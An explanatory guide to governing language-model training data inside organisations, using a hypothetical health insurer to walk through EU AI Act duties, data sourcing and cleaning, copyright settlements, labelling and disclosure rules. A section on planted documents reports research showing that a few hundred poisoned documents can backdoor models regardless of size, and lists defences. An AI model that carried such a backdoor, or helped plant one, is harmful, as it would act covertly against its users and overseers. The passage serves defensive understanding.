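# Governing training data and language models inside organisations: ethics, privacy, impact assessment, monitoring and enforcement

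## What does it mean to govern training data and a language model, and whose job is it?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from examples, called training data, which for the largest models run to trillions of words, mostly from the web. Governing the data and the model means deciding what may go into the training, how the model may behave and where people may use it, and then checking that people follow those decisions. Laws on privacy, discrimination and copyright all apply, and since 2024 the European Union has also had a law specifically on AI, the AI Act.

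Most organisations that face these duties have never built a model. They adapt one that another company made and use it on their own customers. A hypothetical health insurer, for example, downloads an open-weight model, whose maker publishes the trained numbers (the weights) for others to run. The insurer trains the model further on two million customer letters, then uses it to draft replies to customers and to summarise insurance applications for the staff who set premiums.

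### How a language model is made and used

The first step is pretraining, in which the maker collects a very large body of text, filters it, and adjusts billions of weights until the model predicts the text well. The maker decides which sources to use, whether to respect a publisher's objection, and how much personal information to strip out. These choices are the hardest to reverse, because deleting a document afterwards does not delete its effect on the weights. The insurer has no say in these choices, but they affect the model it uses.

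Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples to teach a model a task or style. The maker usually fine-tunes the model to follow instructions, and the insurer then does its own fine-tuning. The insurer has to decide which letters to include, whether to keep names and diagnoses in them, and what counts as a good reply. If it includes letters from years when it handled complaints badly, the model will learn to do the same.

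At release, someone decides which purposes the model is fit for and sets the terms of use. The maker issues a licence and documentation, while the insurer requires test results and a signature before staff get access. Once the model is in use, the company decides what instructions it receives, which documents it can look up, how its output is filtered, what records to keep, and whether a person reads each text before it has any effect.

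The steps form a loop because the conditions a model works in change. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to each stays the same, as when applications start to mention a new drug. In concept drift, the right answer changes, for instance because the insurer has revised what its pricing staff need to know. The usual remedy is retraining, which reopens every earlier decision about data. The same survey counts 48 techniques for altering a model after its initial training, some of which leave the weights unchanged.

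### Which duties fall on the insurer

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts AI systems into four levels of risk: banned practices, high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, limited-risk uses, and the many remaining uses with minimal or no risk. A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks. A model is one component of a system, the finished tool that also includes instructions, screens and filters. An organisation can be responsible for the system without being responsible for the model inside it.

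Most duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a model or system (or has one developed) and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work.

The maker of the open-weight model is a provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform firms that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and, if it has no base in the EU, appoint a representative there. A free and open-source licence can remove the documentation and representation duties, but the provider must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary. The exemption requires both published weights and a licence that allows use, modification and redistribution without monetisation.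 Models with "systemic risk" never qualify, and the Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps).

Fine-tuning makes the insurer a provider of the model only if the fine-tuning is enormous. The Commission draws the line at one third of the computation that went into the original. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, or word fragment. Suppose the letters average 500 tokens, a billion in all, and the model has 70 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens. Then:

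- one pass over the letters takes 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion, or about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations;
- one third of the original training is ⅓ × 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

The insurer is below the threshold by a factor of 5,000. If the insurer cannot find or estimate the original figure, it can use the fallback threshold given by the law firm Freshfields, which is one third of 10²³ operations for models without systemic risk. It would still be about 80 times below that. Even above the threshold, it would only have to document its own changes and the new data.

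This reading comes from Commission guidelines, which do not bind the courts. Computation is also a crude measure of how much a model has changed. Afdideh and colleagues cite Hacker and Holweg's objection that editing particular facts in the weights, or steering the model's internal signals while it runs, can alter behaviour substantially with almost no computation.

Whether the system is high-risk under the EU's AI Act depends on its use. *The AI Act and its application in the insurance sector*, from the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, lists as high-risk the AI systems meant for risk assessment and pricing of individuals in life and health insurance. Drafting replies to letters falls outside that description, but summarising applications probably falls inside it, since the people who read the summaries set premiums. The insurer could argue that a summary is only preparatory work, which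 the Act exempts if it poses no significant risk. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and condensing a named applicant's medical history for a pricing decision looks much like profiling. The Commission's guidance on this point was still in draft in July 2026, according to *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026), a summary for Europe's actuarial association.

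If the summaries are high-risk, the insurer becomes a provider by building the system and putting it into service under its own name. It then has to manage risks, check data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, arrange human oversight and test accuracy. An insurer that buys a finished product may still take on these duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system by rebranding it, modifying it substantially, or changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. *EU AI Act defining key roles in the value chain*, by the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that an organisation that modifies a system and then uses it is both provider and deployer. As deployer, the insurer must also train its staff to question the summaries and explain decisions to applicants who ask.

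The insurer can expect some help from the model's maker. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, requires the supplier of a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider what information, technical access and assistance the provider will get. Suppliers of free open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model, and a breach can bring a fine. It is not obvious how an insurer would get a signed agreement from a company whose model it simply downloaded.

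### When the AI Act's rules apply

The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules for systems like the insurer's from their original date of 2 August 2026. The European Union made this change in July, on the grounds that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight bans; duty to promote AI literacy among staff (softer since July 2026) |
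| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models, without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | End of the grace period for general-purpose models on the market before August 2025 |
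| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including health insurance pricing |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

A system already in service when the high-risk rules start comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An insurer that launches a system in mid-2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore stay outside these rules for years. It is unclear whether retraining the system each year on new letters counts as a significant change. Privacy, insurance and discrimination law already apply to the insurer.

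### Where the duties come from, and how binding they are

Law binds an organisation whether or not it agreed, and an authority can fine it for a breach. Technical standards are voluntary, but a law can give organisations a benefit for following one. Under the AI Act, if a provider follows a "harmonised" standard, one the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

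Few such standards exist so far. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated to October 2026). Their first standard sets requirements for a provider's quality management system and is described in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It gained harmonised status on 14 October 2026, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The rest are still in preparation.

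A contract binds only its parties. The insurer enters one when it accepts the model's licence, and it may sign others with a cloud company or with employers who buy cover for their staff. Contracts can divide work and liability, but they can shift statutory duties only where the law allows it. Article 25, as worded on activeMind.legal's *Article 25* page, allows this for rebranding but not for substantial modification.

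A public promise, such as an ethics charter, is the weakest of the four, although consumer law can penalise a company that misleads customers with one. Some promises carry more legal weight. For example, signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but the Commission accepts adherence to it as a way to demonstrate compliance. Adherence does not, however, create the presumption of compliance that comes with following a harmonised standard.

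The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, is one of two voluntary documents that recur in company policies. It groups the work under four functions. "Govern" covers policies, roles and training; "map" covers a system's purpose and the people it may affect; "measure" covers testing; and "manage" covers deciding which risks to treat and responding when something fails. Organisations can choose which parts to use, and NIST issues no certificate for following it. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) credits the framework with involving many stakeholders and supporting repeated improvement, but finds little guidance in it on assigning specific responsibilities across an organisation.

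ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for an AI management system, the set of policies, roles and routines through which an organisation runs its AI work. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets it. The organisation must set objectives, assess risks and effects on people, carry out internal audits, and have top management review the results. An annex lists controls, including several on data acquisition, quality, provenance and preparation, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues judge the standard's lines of accountability clearer than NIST's, but doubt that organisations with scattered decision-making have the capacity to carry it out. Certification does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

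### Policy, control and evidence

All these documents mix policies, controls and evidence, which are worth keeping apart. Suppose the insurer accepts a duty to keep customers' names and diagnoses out of the fine-tuning data. The policy is a statement, approved by the board, that no letter containing a name or diagnosis enters training. A control is a step that carries out the policy, such as running a program that finds and masks these details, together with having two employees read 1,000 masked letters before each training run. Evidence lets someone else confirm that the step happened and worked. Here it would be the version of the program, the date, the number of letters it changed, the misses the two readers found, and the name of the manager who accepted the result.

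Each can exist without the others. A company may have the policy and no program. It may run the program but keep no record, so nobody can later establish which letters went in. Or it may hold a complete file of signatures for a program that misses one name in ten, which it would learn only from the readers' count of misses.

### Who does the work

At the insurer, the board approves the policy and decides how much risk to accept. The product owner, who manages the summarising tool, runs the controls and makes the daily decisions. The privacy officer advises on the use of the letters. EU law forbids the company from telling this officer how to do the job, but the company still makes the decision and bears the liability. A review committee of lawyers, actuaries, medical staff and customer service staff examines new uses before launch, and its value depends largely on whether it can refuse them.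 Internal audit later tests whether the controls ran, and reports to the board because the product owner should not judge her own tool.

Responsibility can get lost between these people. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues, from Stanford University and the luxury group LVMH, spent a year from June 2024 studying a multinational with more than 50 business units, using interviews, written answers and internal documents. Every unit had to devise its own way of complying with the group's charter on fairness, explainability and privacy, while the central means of checking compliance was still being developed. The researchers found inconsistent accountability for overseeing risk. They connect this to the "many hands" problem: when responsibility is spread over departments and countries, it becomes hard to say who answers for a result. More than half of the deployed AI systems were joint projects with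 the group level, which probably made responsibility harder to assign. The study covers one company, and more than half of the research team works for LVMH, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is. The same problem could easily arise at the insurer if the data team writes the masking program, the product owner assumes that the privacy officer has tested it, and the privacy officer assumes that the data team has.

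### A sample framework

Many published frameworks try to cover the whole job, from data collection to the model's retirement. *Data and AI governance* (Abhishek, Erickson and Bandopadhyay, 2025) is a typical one, aimed mainly at bias. When collecting data, an organisation should verify sources, manage consent, anonymise sensitive information and audit whether the data represent different groups. When preparing and labelling data, it should look for imbalances, employ diverse labelling teams, and keep data sheets and version histories. During development, it should use fairness-aware algorithms, test the model with hostile inputs and apply techniques for explaining outputs. It should compare performance across groups before release, and afterwards use dashboards, audits and a procedure for incidents.

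A candidate model must score above a set threshold on a bias evaluation, or it goes back for retraining and a review of its data. Once the model is in use, a guardrail scores each output, blocks those below the threshold and has the model try again with extra instructions. For the insurer, the bias evaluation would test the summarising tool before launch, and the guardrail would check each summary before it reached the pricing staff.

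This is a useful list of controls, and most of it would fit the insurer, but Abhishek and colleagues say little about who does the checking. They give independent review boards one sentence and mention audits in passing. They do not settle who appoints the reviewers, whether reviewers can stop a launch, who sets the threshold, or who reads the audit. Another language model does the scoring, and they acknowledge that a judge trained on much the same English-language, Western text may share the blind spots of the model it scores. They leave testing the framework's effectiveness across industries to future research.

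## How should training data be chosen, cleaned and lawfully acquired?

Training data goes through several steps before it reaches the model, and most of them discard some of it. The maker of a large model picks sources, checks whether it may use them, copies the text, removes duplicates, filters out poor-quality and illegal material, pays people to label examples and approves the result. The health insurer does much the same with its two million letters, but it can only judge the data used to train its open-weight model from outside.

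### Choosing the sources

A source can be full of spam or abuse, and even a clean one can cover too narrow a range of people or topics. Customers who write letters to the insurer are probably older than average and more likely to have a complaint. A model fine-tuned on their letters will get few examples of the questions that other customers ask by phone.

The usual control is to inspect a sample before collecting the rest, and China's national standard for generative AI services sets a numerical limit for this check. The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and was translated into English by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). A developer must check a random sample from each website, supplier or ready-made dataset, and may not collect from it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collection,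 the developer must repeat the check on the data it received. It must also use several sources for each language and each type of data.

### Licences, opt-outs and crawling

Text that anyone can read online is usually still under copyright. EU law lets a company copy text for data mining if it has lawful access to the text and the rights-holder has not objected in a machine-readable form. The most common way to object is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that crawlers (programs that visit and copy web pages) should not visit. The Chinese standard also forbids collecting pages that robots.txt disallows.

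The signal is crude because it covers a website rather than a work, so a publisher can block crawlers from its own site and still find its novels on other sites. Crawlers can also ignore the file. Objections tend to come late, and a site that blocked crawlers in 2025 may already be in a crawl from 2020.

A developer can respect opt-outs made after a crawl by checking sites' current robots.txt files and removing those that have since opted out from its old crawl data. The Swiss institutions behind Apertus, an openly documented model from 2025, did this. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect by training small models with and without the sites that had opted out. General knowledge hardly declined, but results in specialised fields such as biomedicine got worse when the major publishers were missing, so a health insurer would have reason to test for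 this.

The main control on crawling is a record of each document's address, the date it was copied and the opt-out setting at that time. In the method given in CSET's translation, an assessor samples at least 1,000 items that the developer collected itself and looks for a record of each, then checks another 100 for material whose owner had forbidden collection. Bought data needs a valid contract and evidence from the seller of its origin, and the developer may not use the data without that evidence.

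### The authors' settlement

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, downloaded books from the pirate libraries Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and authors sued it in California. Before the case settled, the judge distinguished legally purchased books, which AI companies could use for training, from illegally obtained ones, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026).

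The settlement became final in July 2026 with the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Anthropic must pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,000 per work before fees and costs. By April, rights-holders had claimed 91.3% of the works. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files and every copy that came from them, unless the law requires it to keep them. Courthouse News reports that the deadline is 30 days after final judgment.

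Anthropic did not have to destroy a model. One author asked for that, but the court held that the request went beyond the settlement. Anthropic had stated that no model it released commercially was trained on any part of the two collections. If that is true, the company is paying for how it acquired and kept the books, even though no commercially released model was trained on them. A data team should therefore check where a file came from before saving it, because checking just before training is too late.

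The Anthropic settlement does not bind other courts, and it covers only the company's copying and use of the listed books before 25 August 2025. Authors can still sue over what the models produce and over anything Anthropic does later.

### Using only openly licensed text

A developer can avoid much of this risk by training only on text that is out of copyright or that the owner has released under an open licence. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of such text for *The Common Pile v0.1* from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code and old books, and documented how they did it. They then trained two models with 7 billion weights each. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 of the same size, which were trained with similar amounts of computation, but did worse on some tests of everyday common sense.

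So the loss in quality was small at that scale. However, the comparison is with models from 2023, and leading models are now trained on far more text than the collection holds. Open licences also need checking, because people sometimes post other people's work under a licence they had no right to grant.

### Duplicates and quality filters

The web contains many duplicate documents. A program can find exact copies by computing a hash of each document, a short code that is the same for identical files. It can find near copies by splitting documents into short overlapping runs of words and measuring how many runs two documents share. Deduplication saves computation, stops a text from gaining influence merely because many sites copied it, and helps protect privacy, since models memorise repeated text more readily. It also makes tests more reliable, because if the same letter is in both the training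 set and the test set, the insurer may be measuring the model's memory instead of its skill.

Deduplication can also remove too much. Suppose 10,000 customers wrote nearly identical letters about the same rejected claim. A loose setting would keep only one of them, and the model would not learn that the question is common. An organisation can check for this by having someone read a sample of what the program deleted as well as what it kept.

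Quality filters score each document and drop those with low scores. Some are simple rules about length or forbidden words. Others are classifiers, small models trained on examples of good and bad text, so their scores depend on which examples were labelled good or bad. A classifier trained on encyclopaedia articles will mark down a customer's ungrammatical letter, and may mark down whole dialects. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, treats data cleaning and provenance tracking as the main defences before training begins.

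An alternative to deletion is the system that Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) propose in *MASCRDM*. A language model reviews each batch of text for discriminatory content during training, then either reduces the weight of a flagged passage or rewrites it. They report less bias on their benchmark with reasonable language performance. The drawback of rewriting for the insurer is that the training set would contain letters that no customer wrote.

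### Removing illegal material

LAION-5B is a dataset of 5.8 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. LAION, a German non-profit, published it for research, and companies also used it, including for the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 researchers reported in the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* that the dataset contained known images of child sexual abuse. They had found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media. LAION, which had filtered for such material before release, withdrew the dataset at once.

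LAION repaired the dataset by comparing hashes of its images with child protection organisations' lists of hashes of known abuse images. Developers can find matches this way without opening the files. LAION (2024) obtained 16.2 million hashes from organisations in Britain and Canada, and more from Stanford. It removed 2,236 links and published the cleaned dataset in August 2024. LAION could check for matches because it had already computed hashes of its own images in early 2023, to detect whether someone had swapped the picture behind a link.

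LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, but the bound covers only images the partner organisations already knew about. A hash list cannot identify a new image, and the exact hashes LAION used would also miss a known image that someone had resized. As a precaution, LAION also removed about 65 million pairs that had both a high score from an automatic "unsafe" filter and suspicious words in the text, roughly 29,000 for every link on the lists. It concluded that filters alone are not reliable enough to keep abuse images out of a web-scale dataset. The removals did not change models already trained on the old version.

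Some large companies now scan their data for child abuse material before training. In 2025, Amazon scanned billions of items, removed 1,098,047 of them and reported them all to NCMEC, the US centre that receives reports of such material. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of the reported items, and the remaining 99.6% were false alarms.

These false alarms have little effect on the training set, which loses about a million items out of billions, but they are a much greater burden on the people who receive the reports. NCMEC found no actionable information in 1.1 million reports from Amazon. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) says child safety officials complained that Amazon had not provided information about the material's source, which could hinder the police. A developer probably needs a cautious threshold for removing items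 and a stricter one for reporting them, with prompt human review of items that fall between the two where the law allows it. It also has to keep the address of every item it removes. Apart from Amazon's reports, NCMEC received more than 12,000 in 2025 that involved abuse material in AI training data.

### Planted documents

In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in the training data to change how a model behaves. These documents may look harmless, which makes them harder to recognise than illegal images. The change is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, so ordinary tests can miss it.

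In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. A few hundred planted documents were enough to poison each one, even though the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In fine-tuning, too, the number of planted examples mattered more than their share of the data. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

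The finding has limits. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, notes that the backdoors were simple and triggered only low-stakes behaviour. Leading models are much larger than the ones in the experiment, and Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Still, the size of a large dataset offers less protection than people had thought.

The insurer is exposed because anyone can send it a letter. It can cap the number of letters from a single sender, restrict who may edit the training files and store a hash of each letter on arrival to detect later changes. After fine-tuning, it can compare the new model's answers with the old one's on a fixed set of questions, though this will find a backdoor only by chance. The Chinese standard requires developers to inspect models regularly for backdoors, but its main text gives no method for finding them.

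### Human labelling

Labellers produce part of the training data by writing example answers, ranking a model's replies, or tagging passages as hateful or acceptable. If their instructions are vague, they will tag similar passages differently, and the model will learn from the inconsistent tags.

The Chinese standard regulates labelling mainly through supervision. Labellers must take training and pass an assessment, and nobody may review their own labelling. A reviewer approves every label that is meant to make the model safer. For other labels, checkers sample each batch, send it back if they find mistakes and discard it if they find illegal content.

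These rules do not cover pay, hours or psychological support, though the work can be distressing. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. Their employer, Sama, was a contractor for OpenAI, which wanted a filter for toxic text. Poor conditions probably also lead to poor data, since a labeller paid per item earns more by reading less carefully. A company that hires a contractor can write hourly pay, daily limits on disturbing material and access to counselling into the contract, then ask the labellers whether they get them.

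At the insurer, the labellers are likely to be customer service staff who mark old replies as good or bad between phone calls. The product owner should set aside enough time for them to do this properly. She should also have two people mark the same few hundred replies separately, because the replies they disagree on will show where the instructions are unclear.

### What the approver has to check

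Someone must then decide whether the data is good enough to train on. If the insurer's summaries for pricing staff are high-risk, Article 10 of the AI Act will govern that decision from December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 10* page sets out the requirements for training, validation and testing data. The data must be relevant to the system's purpose, represent the people concerned well enough, and suit the place and setting where people will use the system. It must also be as accurate and complete as the provider can make it.

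The provider has to be able to explain how it put together its training data. The insurer, for example, has to record that customers sent the letters to settle claims, not to train a model. It has to state its assumptions, such as that the replies it once sent were good ones. It also has to look for gaps in the data and for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take measures against the biases it finds.

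To check whether the letters represent different ethnic groups fairly, the insurer might need data on ethnicity, which EU law protects strictly. A new Article 4a allows providers to use such data in exceptional cases. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the use must be strictly necessary, synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate, and the provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

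Article 10 contains no pass mark. China's standard does, though it measures something different.

| | EU AI Act, Article 10 | China, GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | High-risk AI systems | Generative AI services for the public |
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary standard that supports official registration |
| What counts as good data | Relevant, representative, and as accurate and complete as possible for the purpose | Free of listed risks, including discrimination, privacy breaches and subversion |
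| Check by hand | No figure | At least 4,000 items per type of data, of which 96% must pass |
| Check by machine | No figure | At least 10% of the data, of which 98% must pass |

A dataset has to meet both pass rates, which are in an appendix of reference methods. An item fails if it contains, for example, hatred, someone's private information or content that harms the national image, so the standard is partly a tool of political censorship. An item full of factual errors can still pass. CSET considers it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter provisions, given how fast its AI companies compete.

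### What a 96% pass rate means for two million letters

The insurer could still use the method with its own definitions of faults, such as a name left unmasked, a garbled scan or a reply that gave wrong advice. If its staff read 4,000 letters drawn at random and found faults in 160 (4%), that would suggest about 80,000 faulty letters in the full two million.

The fault rate in the sample may differ slightly from the true rate by chance. Its standard error is √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 4,000), or about 0.31 percentage points. Doubling that gives a 95% margin of roughly 0.6 points, or 12,000 letters, so the true number of faulty letters is probably between 68,000 and 92,000. A dataset whose true fault rate is exactly at the threshold will pass about half the time. If the approver wants to be confident that the true rate is no higher than 4%, she should accept at most about 137 faults in the sample, not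 160.

This gives a useful estimate with little work, but the estimate holds only if the sample is random and the readers notice the faults. If they miss one in four, the real figure is closer to 107,000.

An average fault rate also hides where the faults are. Suppose 1% of the letters, 20,000 in all, are in Turkish, and the scanning software garbled half of them. That adds only half a percentage point to the overall fault rate, so the dataset could pass easily while the model learned Turkish from badly garbled text. The sample would contain about 40 Turkish letters, too few to support firm conclusions. The remedy is to draw a separate sample for each language, period and type of letter that matters. Even then, the samples will not represent customers who never wrote.

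Rare faults are even harder to find. If someone had planted 200 letters, a random sample of 4,000 would have about a two-in-three chance of containing none of them. A sample of that size from LAION-5B would have had roughly a 1-in-650 chance of including any of the 2,236 links that LAION later removed. Even if a reader found such an item, it would count as a single fault in the pass rate, the same as a bad scan. The insurer therefore needs separate limits for its most serious faults, and it has to search all two million letters for them by machine, because no sample small enough for people to read can be relied on to find faults this rare.

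## What must be recorded and disclosed about training data, and is it?

An approver cannot check a dataset if nobody wrote down its history. The basic record is a provenance log, which gives each file's source, the date and terms on which the organisation obtained it, and every later change. Staff or software should fill it in as the work goes on, because details such as a website's opt-out setting on the day of a crawl are hard to reconstruct afterwards.

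A datasheet summarises this history for people who did not do the work. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2018, modelled on the sheets supplied with electronic components. A datasheet covers the dataset's purpose and contents, how the data was collected and cleaned, which uses it suits and who maintains it. A model card is a similar document that gives a trained model's intended uses, test results and known weaknesses.

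Both formats are voluntary, and many developers skip them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, which found that only 44.2% of the models had a model card.

A datasheet for the insurer's letters might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
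| What does it contain? | 2 million customer letters with the replies, about 1 billion tokens; 1% in Turkish |
| Where did it come from? | Claims and complaints archive, 2016 to 2025; no phone calls or web chats |
| Why did customers write? | To settle claims and complaints, not to train a model |
| May we train on it? | See the privacy officer's opinion of 3 March 2026 |
| What did we change? | Masked names, addresses and diagnoses (masking program, version 2.3); removed exact duplicates; rescanned the Turkish letters |
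| How good is it? | 130 faulty letters in a random sample of 4,000 (3.3%) |
| What is it unsuitable for? | Questions from new customers; estimates of what customers in general want |
| Who approved it? | Product owner, 12 May 2026; next review before retraining |

The log behind this page would list every letter by reference number. The insurer could use it to tell a customer whether her letter was used in training, and to find the letter if it had to be removed. The warnings in the datasheet are mainly for colleagues, such as someone who finds the file in 2029 and wants to build a sales chatbot with it.

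### What the EU and California make companies publish

The AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary covers all training from pretraining to fine-tuning, but not documents that a model looks up while in use. Providers must publish it by the day the model reaches the EU market. If they train the model further on data that changes the summary, they must update it every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Providers of models from before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish, and may leave gaps if they explain why they cannot fill them.

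California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI released since 2022. California's *Civil Code section 3111* lists the twelve items that must be disclosed about training data. The law exempts systems whose only purpose is security or flying aircraft, and those made for national defence and available only to federal bodies.

| | EU template | California, AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
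| Content | Types of content, languages | Types of data; how the datasets serve the system's purpose |
| Size | One of three bands for each medium | Number of data points, in ranges if the developer prefers |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each one above 3% of the public data in its medium; a description of the rest | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Licensed or bought data | Whether the provider has licences, and for which media; names of other private datasets only if publicly known | Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets |
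| Crawled websites | Crawlers' names and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, top 10% of domains | No separate item |
| Data about people | Whether the provider trained on users' chats or on data from its other services | Whether the datasets include personal or aggregate consumer information |
| AI-generated data | Which models produced it | Whether the developer used it |
| Copyright | Steps taken to respect opt-outs | Whether the datasets include protected material |
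| Cleaning | Steps taken against illegal content | Whether the developer changed the data, and why |
| Dates | Latest collection date | Collection period; date of first use |
| Format | Compulsory template | The developer's choice |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $2,500 per violation, under a general law on unfair competition |

The EU's size bands for training data are wide. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one model may have been trained on 10,000 times as much text as another in the same band. Providers do not have to disclose how much of the data came from each source.

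The EU requires more detail about some sources of training data than others, partly to protect trade secrets. Providers must name large public datasets, since anyone can download them. For licensed content, they need only confirm that they have licences and tick a box for text, images, audio or video, because the EU reasons that rights-holders already know about their own contracts.

For a website owner, the list of crawled domains matters most. The provider ranks the domains by how much content it took from each and publishes the top 10%. A small or medium-sized company may stop at 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The template gives owners of sites left off the list no right to know whether their site was crawled, although the Commission recommends that providers tell them on request. The AI Office can check whether a provider has completed the template correctly, but it will not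 look for particular works in the training data.

California requires developers to state whether their training data includes copyrighted material or personal information. Almost any large collection of web text includes both, so the answers do little to distinguish one model from another. The bill originally required more detail. According to Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, legislators replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" after objections about trade secrets and feasibility, and allowed ranges in place of exact counts.

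The insurer probably doesn't have to publish anything under either law. In the EU, its fine-tuning is far too small to trigger the duty. California's law covers more of the companies that adapt existing models. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) defines a developer as anyone who makes or substantially modifies a system for use by the public, and fine-tuning counts if it materially changes the system's performance. This definition doesn't seem to cover a tool that only the insurer's staff use, but it would probably cover a chatbot for policyholders in California.

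### What companies have published

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all posted documents about their training data under California's law. OpenAI's is short and names broad categories such as publicly available data, data from partners and data from users. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI, from advertising to YouTube, and acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material and do include some personal or aggregate consumer information. Shen and colleagues judge Anthropic's document the most detailed of the three, but consider none specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. xAI, which makes the Grok models, went to court to block the law.

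In the EU, the largest companies at first published almost nothing in the required form. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reproduced in full what OpenAI, Google and Mistral had disclosed about their newest models' training data, and each disclosure was no longer than a paragraph. All three companies had signed the EU's Code of Practice.

Blankvoort and colleagues looked for summaries in January 2026. Because the law does not specify where summaries must be published, they tried search engines and AI search tools, then checked model repositories, companies' legal pages and technical reports. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Using an index of open-source models, they found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative (for Apertus), the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image-model company Bria AI. They also graded a "data summary" for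 Microsoft's Phi-4, which resembled the template but was not presented as the legally required summary.

An evaluator grades a summary by answering up to 242 questions about it, such as whether it gives the provider's contact details. Each answer earns 1, 0.5 or 0 points, multiplied by a weight for the question's importance. These points are averaged to produce one grade for transparency (clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness) and another for usefulness (how easily people can find, understand and act on the information). A second person checks the scores.

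Apertus scored highest of the first five, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, and Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33% and 25%. For Phi-4, the answer to a question about whether Microsoft had trained on public data was "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

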